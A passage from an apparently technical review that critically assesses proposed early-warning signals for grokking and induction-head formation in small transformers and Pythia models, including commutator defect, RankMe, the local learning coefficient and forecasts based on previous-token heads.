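*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* describes a model with 3.6 million weights that learned to write Shakespeare one character at a time. The researchers generated text throughout training, divided it into windows of 21 words and counted the real words in each. They then divided the variance of these counts by their mean. This ratio is 1 if real words turn up independently at random, and lower if they are spread more evenly. It shifted abruptly between epochs 230 and 250, while the average length of the real words jumped from about 1.5 characters to about 2.5. The ratio detected a change that did not appear in the loss curve, but it gave no advance warning because it shifted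 in the same period as word length.

*Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025) studied networks trained on data from a simple model of magnetism. The entropy of the networks' output, a measure of how disordered it is, was close to zero before and after grokking and large during it.

A third example seems to offer some lead time. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) summarises each network's state as a number and measures how much that number varies across many networks at the same epoch. The variance peaked at epoch 118, 27 epochs before the networks' average test accuracy rose fastest, at epoch 145. However, accuracy starts rising before it rises fastest, so some of those 27 epochs may fall within the transition. Also, nobody can recognise a peak until it has passed.

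Variance between runs can also peak without any change in the fluctuations of a single run. Suppose each network's state jumps from 0 to 1 at a different time. When a fraction q of the networks have jumped, the variance between them is q(1 − q), which rises from zero to a maximum of 0.25 when half have jumped, then falls back to zero.

A nowcast can still be useful if the developer can act on it immediately. Hu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing*, used one while training a language model with 1.5 billion weights by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. They watched for the point where the reward began to rise more slowly and the model's answers stopped getting shorter and began to lengthen. Briefly training the model on worked solutions at that point improved its final performance, especially when it could make many attempts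 at a problem. The same training at step 400, after the turning point, sharply reduced performance, and further reinforcement learning only restored the earlier level. The turning point was visible in ordinary logs of reward and answer length, but the experiment did not identify a circuit behind it.

### How often must a log be sampled?

Even if critical slowing down occurs before a circuit forms, many existing records are too sparse to reveal it. If a network recovers from disturbances in about 100 steps and researchers save checkpoints only every 1,000 steps, the autocorrelation between successive checkpoints is about exp(−10), or 0.00005. If recovery took three times as long, the autocorrelation would rise only to about exp(−3.3), or 0.04. With 100 checkpoints, the standard error of an autocorrelation near zero is about 0.1, so this rise would be too small to detect.

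Public checkpoints can be too far apart to show a transition happening. Howe examined Pythia models around when they learned to continue repeated sequences. Repetition improved their predictions by only 0.022 nats at 1.07 billion tokens, but by 9.7 nats at the next checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion tokens. A statistic that needs a series of measurements leading up to the transition can't work with checkpoints this far apart.

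A log with a value for every step solves this problem, but it still needs enough values in each window. For a simple process like the one in the theory, the standard error of the estimated autocorrelation is roughly

√((1 − ρ²)/n)

where n is the number of values. With ρ = 0.9 and n = 100, this is about 0.04. If the recovery rate halves, autocorrelation rises from 0.90 to 0.95 and variance doubles. The table compares these increases with the standard error of the difference between two separate windows.

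| Values per window | Rise in autocorrelation, in standard errors | Rise in variance, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 9.3 | 7.6 |

With 100 values per window, a real halving of the recovery rate would look like chance. With 1,000 values, the halving would be fairly clear, but only five to seven separate windows would fit before the induction ability appeared in Howe's 30 small transformers. Longer windows would give more precise estimates, but there would be fewer of them and the warning would come later.

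The minibatch loss also varies from step to step partly because each minibatch contains different examples, and this variation is unrelated to how quickly the network recovers. If this sampling noise has ten times the variance of the fluctuations that do reflect recovery, the measured autocorrelation is one eleventh of the true value. A rise from 0.90 to 0.95 then appears as a rise from 0.082 to 0.086, and detecting it from successive values would take hundreds of thousands of steps per window.

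Measuring the loss on the same examples every time removes this source of noise. Karlov and Kravatskiy did this for a network that compresses and reconstructs sentences. When they made the network rely less on its compressed code, MG fell more consistently when calculated from the loss on 16 fixed sentences than from the minibatch loss. The extra evaluations took up most of the computing time spent on monitoring. A program can calculate the weight norm exactly from the weights, without extra evaluations. But the norm combines movement in every direction into one number, and the direction in which a circuit is forming may contribute very little.

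## Do measures of geometry give earlier notice?

Geometric measures use more of the available information than the logs in the previous section, which reduce a whole network to one number per step. Some describe the shape of the loss surface around the current weights, and others describe the arrangement of the network's internal activity. In several studies, such measures changed thousands of steps before an ability appeared.

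A long lead is weak evidence by itself, because a measure that always changes early in training will change before anything the network learns late, even if the two are unrelated. A useful measure should change only in runs where the ability later appears, or change sooner in runs where the ability appears sooner.

### Does the order of two training steps matter?

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, proposes an alarm for grokking called the commutator defect. A program takes one gradient step on minibatch A and then one on minibatch B. It returns to the starting weights and takes the two steps in the opposite order. If the loss surface has no curvature, both routes end at the same place. On a curved surface they usually do not, just as walking east and then north on a globe leads to a different place from walking north and then east. The defect compares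 the gap between the two end points with the lengths of the steps:

D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ × ‖ηg_B‖)

Here θ_AB and θ_BA are the end points, η is the step size, g_A and g_B are the gradients on the two minibatches, and double bars mean length. For a network with a single weight and small steps, this becomes

D ≈ |h_B g_A − h_A g_B| / |g_A g_B|

where h_A and h_B are the curvatures of the loss on each minibatch. With curvatures of 1 and 3 and both gradients equal to 1, the defect is 2. If both gradients shrink to 0.1 and the curvatures stay the same, it rises to 20. The defect can therefore grow tenfold without any change in curvature. This is a reason for caution, because gradients shrink once a network has memorised its training data, whether or not it will later generalise. Curvature often shrinks at the same time, which would offset at least part of the effect.

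Xu's method raises an alarm when the median of five measurements exceeds both 20 and ten times its level at the start of training. Each measurement requires four gradient computations, so taking five every 100 steps increases training compute by roughly 20%.

Xu tested the alarm on two tasks. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In Dyck, it reports how deeply nested each position is in a string of parentheses. On SCAN, 12 of 13 runs grokked. The alarm came before grokking in 11 of them, by 800 to 112,000 steps, and never sounded in the twelfth. On Dyck, it came first in all 15 runs that grokked, by 200 to 65,000 steps.

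These are long leads, but an alarm that always sounded at step 1,000 would have done slightly better. It would have come before grokking in all 27 runs, because the earliest grokking occurred at step 1,200.

The time of the alarm also reveals little about when grokking will come. These six runs show how loose the connection is:

| Task | Learning rate | Step of alarm | Step of grokking |
|---|---|---|---|
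| SCAN | 0.0005 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| SCAN | 0.0005 | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| SCAN | 0.0005 | 1,500 | 16,000 |
| Dyck | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 44,000 |
| Dyck | 0.0001 | 9,000 | 32,000 |
| Dyck | 0.0001 | 13,500 | 29,000 |

Among the three Dyck runs, the one with the earliest alarm grokked last. Across both tasks, Xu's results include 17 pairs of runs that share a task and a learning rate but have different alarm times. The run with the earlier alarm grokked first in nine pairs and second in eight, which is no better than chance.

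### A formula that fits too well

Xu fitted a power law to the 11 SCAN runs:

lead = 0.149 × t^1.18

where t is the step at which the network groks. The fit looks excellent, with an R² of 0.990. Because the exponent is above 1, Xu concludes that slower runs get proportionally more warning.

But the lead is t minus the step of the alarm, so t appears on both sides of the equation. If the alarm always sounded at step 1,000, the lead would be t − 1,000. Fitting the same kind of curve to these hypothetical leads for the same 11 runs gives an exponent of 1.21 and an R² of 0.985. Any alarm that sounded early and at roughly the same time in every run would produce a close fit and an exponent above 1.

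The formula also fails for long runs. Beyond about 39,000 steps, it gives a lead longer than the run. For the slowest run, which grokked at step 115,000, it gives a lead of about 140,000 steps, which would put the alarm about 25,000 steps before training began.

To use the formula as a forecast, a developer would have to solve it for t, given the step at which the alarm sounded. For an alarm at step 1,000, the formula has two solutions, which put grokking near either step 2,600 or step 33,000. It has no solution for an alarm at step 3,000, which is when the alarm sounded in the slowest run.

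### Does the defect rise when no grokking follows?

Xu reports no false positives among six control runs without weight decay, but this figure counts the control runs that grokked. Xu does not report how many set off the alarm, which is the number needed to assess false positives.

An earlier experiment suggests that false alarms could be common. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, trained small transformers on six operations modulo 97. Four of them grokked, and the defect rose 600 to 1,600 steps beforehand. The other two, a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab, never grokked, but the defect grew 30- to 50-fold anyway. That is well past the tenfold threshold for an alarm, although the second condition, a defect above 20, may have prevented some alarms. Xu concludes that a rise in the defect is necessary for grokking but not sufficient. However, the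 SCAN run grokked without an alarm, so a rise large enough to detect may not be necessary.

Xu also changed the training process to test whether the defect plays a causal role. Some changes added noise or gave the weights a single push to try to increase the defect. Others suppressed movement outside the few directions in which the weights had mostly moved during an ordinary run.

| Change | Modular arithmetic | SCAN | Dyck |
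|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | No effect | Grokked sooner | Grokked sooner |
| Single push | No effect | Did not grok | Grokked sooner |
| Removed movement in other directions | Did not grok | Grokked later | Grokked later |
| Penalised movement in other directions | Did not grok | Did not grok | Grokked later |

Suppression slowed or prevented grokking on all three tasks, but this is weak evidence about the defect itself. In the arithmetic experiments, there were at most a few dozen main directions in a network with about 290,000 weights. Restricting movement to so few directions might slow almost any learning.

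The evidence from increasing the defect is mixed, and one effect is smaller than reported. Xu reports a 32% speed-up on SCAN relative to the fastest unmodified run, but that run took 9,500 steps and the run with added noise took 8,500, a speed-up of about 11%. In Xu's main experiment, three unmodified runs at the same learning rate had all grokked by step 7,200.

### Collapse and recovery of internal activity

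Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, looked for warnings in the network's internal activity. The main measure, RankMe, estimates how many directions that activity uses. Billa ran 200 examples of a task through the network and treated the final layer's response to each one as a point in space. The singular values of this cloud of points measure its extent along a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each singular value by their total gives a share s_i, and

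RankMe = exp(−Σ s_i ln s_i)

Three equal shares give a RankMe of 3. Shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1.9, because most of the activity lies along one direction.

Billa trained six transformers, with 405,000 to 151 million weights, on eight tasks such as copying, sorting and multiplication. Each task had three levels of difficulty, giving 144 combinations of model, task and level. A model counted as having acquired an ability once its accuracy stayed at or above 50% for three checkpoints in a row.

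In all cases, RankMe fell sharply in the first 200 to 1,000 steps and then recovered. For modular arithmetic it fell to about 2 in every model, which matches the circle that Nanda and colleagues found in their network. On the hard tasks (addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication), accuracy rose only later. With three random seeds per model, RankMe fell before the model gained the ability in all 54 hard cases at the middle level of difficulty.

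This perfect score is weak evidence, because Billa sorted tasks into easy and hard mainly by how late the models learned them. In the main set of runs, the models learned the hard tasks at the middle level between steps 2,600 and 6,900, so a collapse in the first 1,000 steps had to come before them. Across all three levels, the score fell to 89% in two of the larger models. The exception was probably single-digit multiplication, which both models learned by step 900.

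On easy tasks there was often no warning. Models learned to compare two numbers within about 100 to 1,100 steps, in many cases while the collapse was still under way. Billa presents this as a limit on the method, because a gap can appear only when a task is hard for the model. It also means that someone would need to know already that an ability will arrive late before treating the collapse as a warning.

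False alarms were almost impossible to measure, because the models acquired the ability in 142 of the 144 combinations. The two exceptions were both in two-digit multiplication. The smallest model never reached 50% accuracy, and Billa stopped training the largest before the ability was expected to appear. Only the smallest model is therefore a real negative case, and since RankMe collapsed on every task in every model, it presumably gave a false alarm there.

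RankMe's lowest value separated hard tasks from easy ones, but among tasks of the same class it predicted the order in which the network learned them no better than chance.

### A lead of 49,000 steps

The most striking result comes from the language model Pythia-2.8B, which Billa tested on logical deduction, where a model has to work out the order of several items from clues. RankMe on these prompts reached its minimum at step 32 and had recovered by step 1,000. Accuracy was still 0% at step 10,000, but rose to 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at step 143,000. Billa counts the lead from the recovery to step 50,000, or about 49,000 steps.

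The length of this lead depends on how emergence is defined. With the 50% threshold that Billa used for the small models, the lead would be about 142,000 steps. If the ability began to emerge soon after step 10,000, the lead would be closer to 9,000 steps.

In the smaller Pythia-410M, RankMe also reached a minimum at step 32, at 6.8 compared with 7.8 in the larger model. But the smaller model's accuracy on logical deduction peaked at 28% and then fell to 4%, so nearly the same early signal preceded very different outcomes in the two models. RankMe also collapsed early on seven easier benchmarks, where Billa found no useful lead time.

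A more specific sign came from linear probes, simple classifiers that read information out of a network's internal activity. At the last checkpoint before the smallest model learned to copy five digits, the model got no full answers right, but a probe identified the correct next token 81% of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one requires a whole answer and the other a single token. Some probes also scored well on networks with random weights. Still, a probe tests for information about a particular task, whereas the early collapse happens on all tasks.

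The result also depends on which event the warning is meant to precede. A model's log-probability for the right answer passed the midpoint of its total rise 3 to 15 times earlier in training than its accuracy passed 50%. With that midpoint as the event, RankMe came first in only 22% of hard cases in the 85-million-weight model. Billa prefers accuracy because models at the midpoint still got at most 15% of answers right. A rise in log-probability could itself be a useful warning, though nobody can locate the midpoint until the run is over.

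In the smallest model, Billa compared RankMe with four other measures on eight hard combinations:

| Measure | What it describes | Changed before the ability | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankMe | Directions used by internal activity | 8 of 8 | Collapses on every task |
| Largest curvature | Steepest bend in the loss surface | 8 of 8 | Swings widely between checkpoints |
| Gradient covariance rank | Variety of gradients across batches | 8 of 8 | Noisy |
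| Gradient effective rank | Variety of gradients across single examples | 3 of 8 | Usually changes too late |
| Local learning coefficient | How quickly loss rises around the current weights | No distinct event | Nothing to set an alarm on |

### The local learning coefficient

The last measure in the table has the most developed theory. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different weights can produce the same behaviour. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) used it to divide training into stages in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*.

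Suppose the weights sit at a minimum of the loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most ε above that minimum. As ε shrinks, so does this volume. Leaving aside a logarithmic factor, it follows

V(ε) ≈ cε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and c is a constant. For a model with two weights, x and y, three simple loss surfaces give these values:

| Loss near the minimum | Region with loss below ε | λ |
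|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | A disc of radius √ε | 1 |
| x² | A strip of width 2√ε | 1/2 |
| x⁴ | A strip of width 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |

A low coefficient means that the weights can move in many ways without raising the loss much. Ordinary curvature does not fully measure this. At its minimum, x⁴ has zero curvature, as a completely flat function does, but its coefficient is 1/4, while the flat function's is 0.

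Nobody can calculate this volume directly for a large network. Hoogland and colleagues estimate the coefficient by letting the weights wander at random near their current position, with a pull towards low loss and another towards the starting point. Then

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss while wandering − loss at the start)

where n is the number of training examples and β sets the strength of the pull towards low loss. On a surface like the first two in the table, each curved direction adds 1/2 to the estimate and each flat direction adds nothing.

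The theory assumes that the weights are at a minimum, which is rarely true during training. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this problem in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* and add that the true learning coefficient of a transformer is unknown. They trust the ranking of the estimates more than their exact values.

### Stages that appear in hindsight

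Hoogland and colleagues trained a two-layer, attention-only language model with about 3 million weights and estimated the coefficient at successive checkpoints. They used plateaus in the curve to divide training into five stages. The model first learned which tokens commonly follow one another, then common longer phrases. Previous-token heads formed in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth, and the model converged in the fifth. Similar stages appeared with other random seeds.

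This is good evidence that the coefficient reflects real changes inside the network, including the two steps in building the induction circuit, but not that it gives advance warning. Hoogland and colleagues describe the coefficient as changing at the same time as the network's structure and behaviour. They also found the plateaus by smoothing the finished curve, and during a run nobody can tell a brief pause from a lasting one until the curve moves again. The direction of change also varied, with the coefficient rising in most stages but falling while the previous-token heads were forming.

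Wang and colleagues made the measure more specific by letting only one attention head's weights vary at a time. The curves for different heads started out similar and then diverged, and heads with the same function ended up with similar curves. This could help a researcher find the part of a network that is changing, but they did not test whether a head's curve changes before its function appears.

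Billa's comparison is evidence against using the coefficient as an early warning. In the smallest model, the coefficient peaked around step 400 and then declined continuously, with no distinct event before any ability appeared. Elsewhere, Billa describes it as rising at the same time as accuracy on modular arithmetic. That is hard to reconcile with a continuous decline, and it would not give advance notice either.

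The theory itself helps to explain why. It describes which region of weights a statistical learner should prefer, given n examples. To a first approximation, the preferred region has the lowest value of

n × loss + λ × ln n

More data can therefore shift the preference towards a region with lower loss and a higher coefficient. In grokking, however, the memorised and general solutions both have almost no training loss, so the first term is about equal for both, and the formula favours the solution with the lower coefficient at any realistic number of examples. This does not explain a delay of thousands of steps. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion, that the coefficient ranks the competing solutions while the dynamics of training determine when the network moves between them.

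### Do the classes separate first?

A simpler measure gives shorter leads but has a closer connection to the event. Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, compares the distance between classes with the spread within each class:

ILDR = average squared distance between class centres / average squared distance of examples from their own centre

For example, when the task is addition modulo 97, all pairs of numbers with the same sum form one class. Golwala measured the ratio on examples outside the training set, so memorising the training data could not raise it directly. The alarm sounds when the ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000.

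In eight runs on multiplication modulo 97, the alarm came 500 to 1,300 steps before accuracy passed 95%, with an average lead of 950 steps. The runs grokked between steps 4,200 and 5,900. In all eight, the weight norm crossed its own threshold 200 to 900 steps after grokking.

Part of the lead comes from counting grokking as having happened only when test accuracy reaches 95%. In a separate experiment with five runs, Golwala measured accuracy 200 steps after the alarm. It was 7.1% in one run, between 31.6% and 36.5% in three, and 99.3% in the last, compared with about 1% for guessing. In most of these runs, grokking was already visible in test accuracy soon after the alarm, so the measure is closer to detecting grokking in progress than the average lead suggests.

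The lead also disappeared when the network had more training data:

| Share of data used for training | Step of alarm | Step of grokking | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12,400 | 15,800 | 3,400 |
| 30% | 3,300 | 3,800 | 500 |
| 40% | 3,500 | 3,000 | −500 |
| 50% | 3,100 | 3,100 | 0 |

Golwala attributes this to the two changes happening at almost the same time when data are plentiful. Another likely cause is the baseline, which is the ratio at step 3,000. The alarm could not have given useful notice in the last two rows because those networks grokked at about that step.

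ILDR's longest lead was 14,800 steps, in a single run that was trained to combine permutations and grokked at step 20,200. But the weight norm gave 12,600 steps of warning in the same run, so ILDR's advantage was only 2,200 steps. Golwala did not evaluate the alarm on ordinary runs that never grokked.

### A bifurcation in the measuring instrument

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, uses a real bifurcation, though it occurs in a clustering model attached to the network and not in the network itself. The clustering model tries to describe the network's internal activity as several round clusters. Its precision, β, is 1 divided by the variance of each cluster along any one direction. When β is small, the clusters are so wide that all their centres settle at the same point. That arrangement becomes unstable when β passes

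β_c = 1 / (variance of the activity along its widest direction)

If that variance is 4, for instance, β_c is 0.25, and separate centres describe the data better once the clusters have a variance below 4. Yang proposes the ratio β/β_c as a warning that usable structure is about to appear.

In 15 runs from grokking experiments, the ratio passed 1 after 34 to 60 steps. Twelve runs later grokked, after averages of 1,250 to 38,150 steps depending on the settings. The other three, which had no weight decay, did not grok within 50,000 steps, yet they ended with the highest ratios. An alarm set to trigger at a ratio of 1 would therefore have gone off in those three runs too.

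Yang interprets the crossing as the point where a network becomes able to grok, with weight decay controlling how long it then takes to do so. This wait was roughly proportional to weight decay to the power −1.23, so halving the weight decay made it about 2.3 times as long. The rule is useful for the task Yang studied, but it forecasts the wait from the weight decay, which the developer chooses before training. The timing of the crossing adds little, because the ratio crosses 1 at almost the same step whatever the weight decay.

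Yang had more success predicting how individual features would develop. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes a model's internal activity as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Yang trained several on Pythia-160M and scored each feature by how consistently it responded to a single part of speech, such as nouns. Before the bifurcation, at about step 261 of 20,000, a feature's score had almost no relation to its final score. By step 1,000, the rank correlation between current and final scores was 0.41.

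The top tenth of features at step 1,000 had an average final score of 0.82, against 0.47 for the bottom tenth. Yang also describes the top group as 12 times better than random selection, but the baseline for that comparison is the 1-in-15 chance of guessing the right part of speech. Features picked at random would have the average score of all features, which must be far higher. The ranking at step 1,000 does forecast which features will end up easy to interpret, but it does not show when Pythia acquired an ability, because Pythia's weights stayed fixed throughout.

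### When to read the measurement

Geometric measures can also mislead researchers who take them at the wrong time. Many studies compare networks at the moment they grok, which assumes that their internal structure is complete by then. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, tested this assumption by continuing to train networks long after they had generalised.

Truong measured the effective rank of the embedding, the table of weights that turns each input number into a list of numbers. Like RankMe, effective rank estimates how many directions matter, but here it is applied to weights instead of activity. At grokking, the effective rank was typically 3 to 5 times its final value in simple networks without attention, and 1.3 to 1.5 times its final value in a transformer. The simple networks took another 17,000 to 18,000 steps to settle, about as long as they had taken to grok.

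The early reading could also hide differences between networks. Truong held the weight norm at various levels during training. At one level, the effective rank fell from 46 at grokking to 42 after long training. At a neighbouring level, it fell from 48 to 12.

A measure that changes mostly after grokking cannot give early warning of it, and when effective rank falls depends on the architecture. In a transformer without layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales activity inside the network, 87% of the fall in effective rank had happened by the time the model grokked. Adding layer normalisation and changing nothing else reduced this to 25%. An alarm tuned on the first design could therefore come too late on the second. These percentages come from only a few runs, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

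Even the final value can be misleading if training stops too early. In some runs with weak weight decay, effective rank settled at about 22 after grokking, then fell to about 4 much later. Truong's audit therefore checks that the measure has levelled off before using its final value as a reference, and marks runs that ended too soon to show whether it had. It also excludes networks that never fully generalised, because including them can create a false pattern.

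Truong cites work by Sivasankar that measures how closely the frequencies used by different parts of a modular-addition network match. On average, this measure reached its final level about 1,700 steps before grokking, whereas effective rank kept falling long afterwards.

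## Can a partly built circuit date the arrival of the whole?

Many of the geometric measures in the previous section change early in every run, whatever the network learns later. Watching for one part of a known circuit is more specific. If that part always forms some time before the rest, researchers can use its arrival to estimate when the whole circuit will work. Such an early internal change is called a precursor. For the induction circuit, the natural candidate is the previous-token head, which induction heads depend on.

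A partly built circuit can predict when the whole will form only if the network makes measurable progress while its performance is still flat. If training were a search that found the circuit by chance, there would be no progress to measure.

### Progress during a plateau

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) tested the blind-search idea on sparse parity, an odd-or-even task like the one Dong used. The network must learn which bits matter. If three of 50 bits matter, there are 19,600 possible sets. Accuracy stays close to 50% for most of the run and then rises quickly.

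A blind search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but Barak and colleagues never saw this in a million trials. Networks that started from the same weights also learned at similar times, even with different minibatches. This is encouraging for forecasting because it means the starting weights largely determined when a network learned.

The theory behind these results explains where the progress comes from. Suppose a single neuron has five inputs, each +1 or −1, two of which determine the answer, and all its weights start at 1. Averaged over all examples, one step of gradient descent raises each of the two relevant weights by 3/16 of the learning rate and lowers each of the other three by 1/16. The relevant inputs therefore stand out from the first step. With more inputs the difference is smaller, so it takes many steps to build up, and accuracy hardly improves until it has. Barak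 and colleagues proved that, in a simplified network with three or more relevant inputs, the share of the wait spent at 49% error or worse approaches 100% as the number of inputs grows, so an alarm based on accuracy would go off only near the end of the wait.

They also plotted a simple measure of hidden progress, the largest change in any weight since the start of training. It grew steadily during the plateau and followed a different course when they trained a network on pure noise. The noise run is a basic kind of negative run, but they did not set an alarm or measure its lead time. Progress may also be harder to see in other settings, such as those where Dong found nearly memoryless waits.

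In their grokking study, Nanda and colleagues measured progress towards a particular circuit, but their main measures required knowing which five frequencies the finished network used. Another measure, the Gini coefficient, describes how unevenly the weights are distributed over all possible frequencies, so a researcher who suspected that frequencies mattered could compute it during a run. However, it rose sharply only in the last phase, when test loss was already falling, so the rise indicates a change already under way rather than predicting one.

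Induction heads also seem to build up gradually. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced the training examples that contributed most to them and found these spread evenly across the run, even though the heads' score jumped within a short period. Influential examples from earlier or later stages also worked better than random ones when the researchers put them into that period, so no special batch of data seems to trigger the circuit.

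### What the training settings can predict

The simplest forecast needs no measurements from inside the network. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, compared 35 language models with 50 million to 6.9 billion weights. They found that induction heads start to form after approximately

number of steps = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

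where B is the number of sequences in a minibatch and C is the context size, the number of tokens in each sequence. Doubling the batch size brings the date forward by 23%, and doubling the context size by 35%. Model size had no detectable effect, so a small, cheap model could help to date the arrival in a larger one with the same settings.

The team later repeated six of the settings with extra random seeds. The table compares the formula with the average over three seeds.

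| Batch size | Context size | Predicted step | Observed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

The formula captures the trend, but its errors in these rows range from 2% to 37%. Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed dates, but part of that agreement comes from measuring dates in tokens instead of steps. The number of tokens is the number of steps multiplied by B and C, so B and C, which vary enormously, are factors in both the predicted and observed values. When the team fitted the formula to 80% of the models and predicted the number of steps for the rest, the formula explained 77% to 93% of the variation.

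Longer contexts may not always bring the induction head forward. In the minimal task that Muşat and colleagues analysed, they delay it. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with other work. In ordinary text, a longer context gives the model more tokens per step and more repetition to learn from, but it also makes the earlier occurrence of a token harder to find. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that the two benefits outweigh this difficulty until the benefits level off, so the formula may fail for very long contexts.

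The training data had more influence on whether the heads formed than on when. Changing how many passages contained repeated pairs of tokens had no significant effect on when the heads formed, but their score rose more steeply with more repetition. In a further experiment with 60 models, the team varied how often a token in artificial text repeated an earlier one and how often the token after it repeated too. When 10% of tokens were repeats, induction heads formed if the next token also repeated at least 30% of the time. When the next token repeated only 10% of the time, they never formed, however common repeated tokens were.

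The formula uses only a run's settings, so it gives the same prediction for every run with the same settings. This may not matter much, because the standard deviation between seeds was only about 2% to 16%. Where it does matter, theory offers some support for watching part of the circuit in each run. In the model Muşat and colleagues studied, the three weights that make up the induction head always grow in the same order.

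### Thirty runs with the same settings

Howe tested this in the 30 runs that differed only in their random seeds. The models were two-layer transformers trained on an artificial language with repeated passages. Howe counted the induction ability as present when repetition improved a model's predictions by at least 2 nats at two evaluations in a row. The alarm went off when any first-layer head gave at least 10% of its attention, on average, to the previous token.

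The alarm based on the previous-token head came 825 to 1,125 steps before the ability, with a median of 975, or about 15% of the time the ability took to arrive. It ranked the runs almost perfectly by when the ability arrived, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The alarm based on training loss had the same correlation but a median lead of only 50 steps, so the previous-token head gave earlier notice but no better ranking.

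The head seems to indicate more than a run's general speed. If some runs were just faster at everything, any early event would rank them correctly, but the timing of the models' first slight improvements at copying had no relation to when the full ability arrived (correlation −0.03).

### From an alarm to a date

To turn the alarm into a forecast, Howe used split conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval from past errors:

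1. For each of 15 calibration runs, forecast that the ability will arrive 975 steps after the alarm.
2. Record how far each forecast was from the truth, and sort these errors by size.
3. For 90% coverage, take the error at position 0.9 × (15 + 1) = 14.4, rounded up to 15. With 15 runs, this is the largest error.
4. Add this error to each new forecast and subtract it to get the two ends of the interval.

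The resulting intervals extended about 150 steps either side of the forecast. The method assumes that the new run comes from the same population as the calibration runs. If so, each of the 16 errors is equally likely to be the largest, and the new run's error has a 1 in 16 chance of being the largest. In Howe's experiment, the intervals covered all 15 remaining runs.

That test still used the original settings. Howe then ran two stricter blind tests, fixing the rules in advance, training new models and scoring the forecasts once. He recorded the rules in a public code repository, not with an independent registry. The first test used a wider model and less repetition, and the circuit arrived within the forecast interval in all 10 runs. The second used a different artificial language, and the circuit arrived within the interval in 9 of 10 runs. Barez and colleagues argue that early-warning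 signals need this kind of prospective test before anyone can rely on them.

The fixed offset then failed. Halving the learning rate made the gap between the alarm and the ability 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Either change would stretch a gap of 975 steps to more than 2,200, far outside the interval. The rule had passed the first two blind tests because the changes made in those tests hardly altered the pace of training.

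The proportion between the two times was more stable. Across 80 runs, the alarm sounded at a median of 84.3% of the time to the ability, with a range of 73.9% to 89.8%. Dividing 1 by these figures gives the new rule:

arrival ≈ 1.19 × time of alarm, with a range of 1.11 to 1.36 times

If a lower learning rate slows every part of training equally, both times increase by the same factor and their ratio stays constant. The similar ratios found with a wider model and with different languages are therefore more informative, though the alarm needed a second signal for one language.

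For an alarm at step 5,300, the two rules can be compared with a forecast that ignores the alarm and uses only the range of arrival times in the 30 original runs:

| Forecast | Central estimate | Window | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of earlier runs, no alarm | None | 5,650–7,400 | 1,750 |
| Fixed offset | 6,275 | 6,125–6,425 | 300 |
| Proportional rule | 6,307 | 5,883–7,208 | 1,325 |

When a developer has already trained many runs with the same settings, the fixed offset is much more precise than the proportional rule, which improves only slightly on having no alarm. The proportional rule is useful when the settings are new and dates from earlier runs no longer apply.

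In a third blind test, with a learning rate Howe had not used before, the proportional rule covered all five runs. This is weaker evidence than the first blind test, because a method whose intervals covered only 70% of runs would still get five out of five about 17% of the time, but ten out of ten only 3% of the time. But the five ratios were all between 1.16 and 1.23, so a much narrower window would also have worked.

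### Does the order hold in public models?

Howe looked for the same sequence in five versions of Pythia, with 70 to 410 million weights. After 1.07 billion tokens, the best previous-token head already gave 37% of its attention to the previous token, about ten times its starting level, but the best induction head scored only 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1. At the next checkpoint, after 2.1 billion tokens, the best induction head scored 0.93.

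Two generations of OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, also fitted the pattern:

| Model | Tokens | Previous-token score | Gain from repetition | Ability present by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1 | 8 billion | 0.43 | 0.71 nats | 12 billion tokens |
| OLMo-2 | 1 billion | 0.22 | −0.14 nats | 21 billion tokens |

This is good evidence that the previous-token head comes first in real language models, but much weaker evidence about dates, because the checkpoints are so far apart. All five Pythia versions also gained the ability between the same two checkpoints, so there was no difference in timing to predict.

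The public models cast doubt on the proportional rule. In Pythia, the alarm came between one and eight checkpoints before the ability. The early checkpoints double in step number (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), so with a lead of eight checkpoints, the alarm must have come at a tiny fraction of the time to the ability, far below 84%. The rule would then have given a date that was far too early. The 10% alarm level may be too low for these models and need recalibrating.

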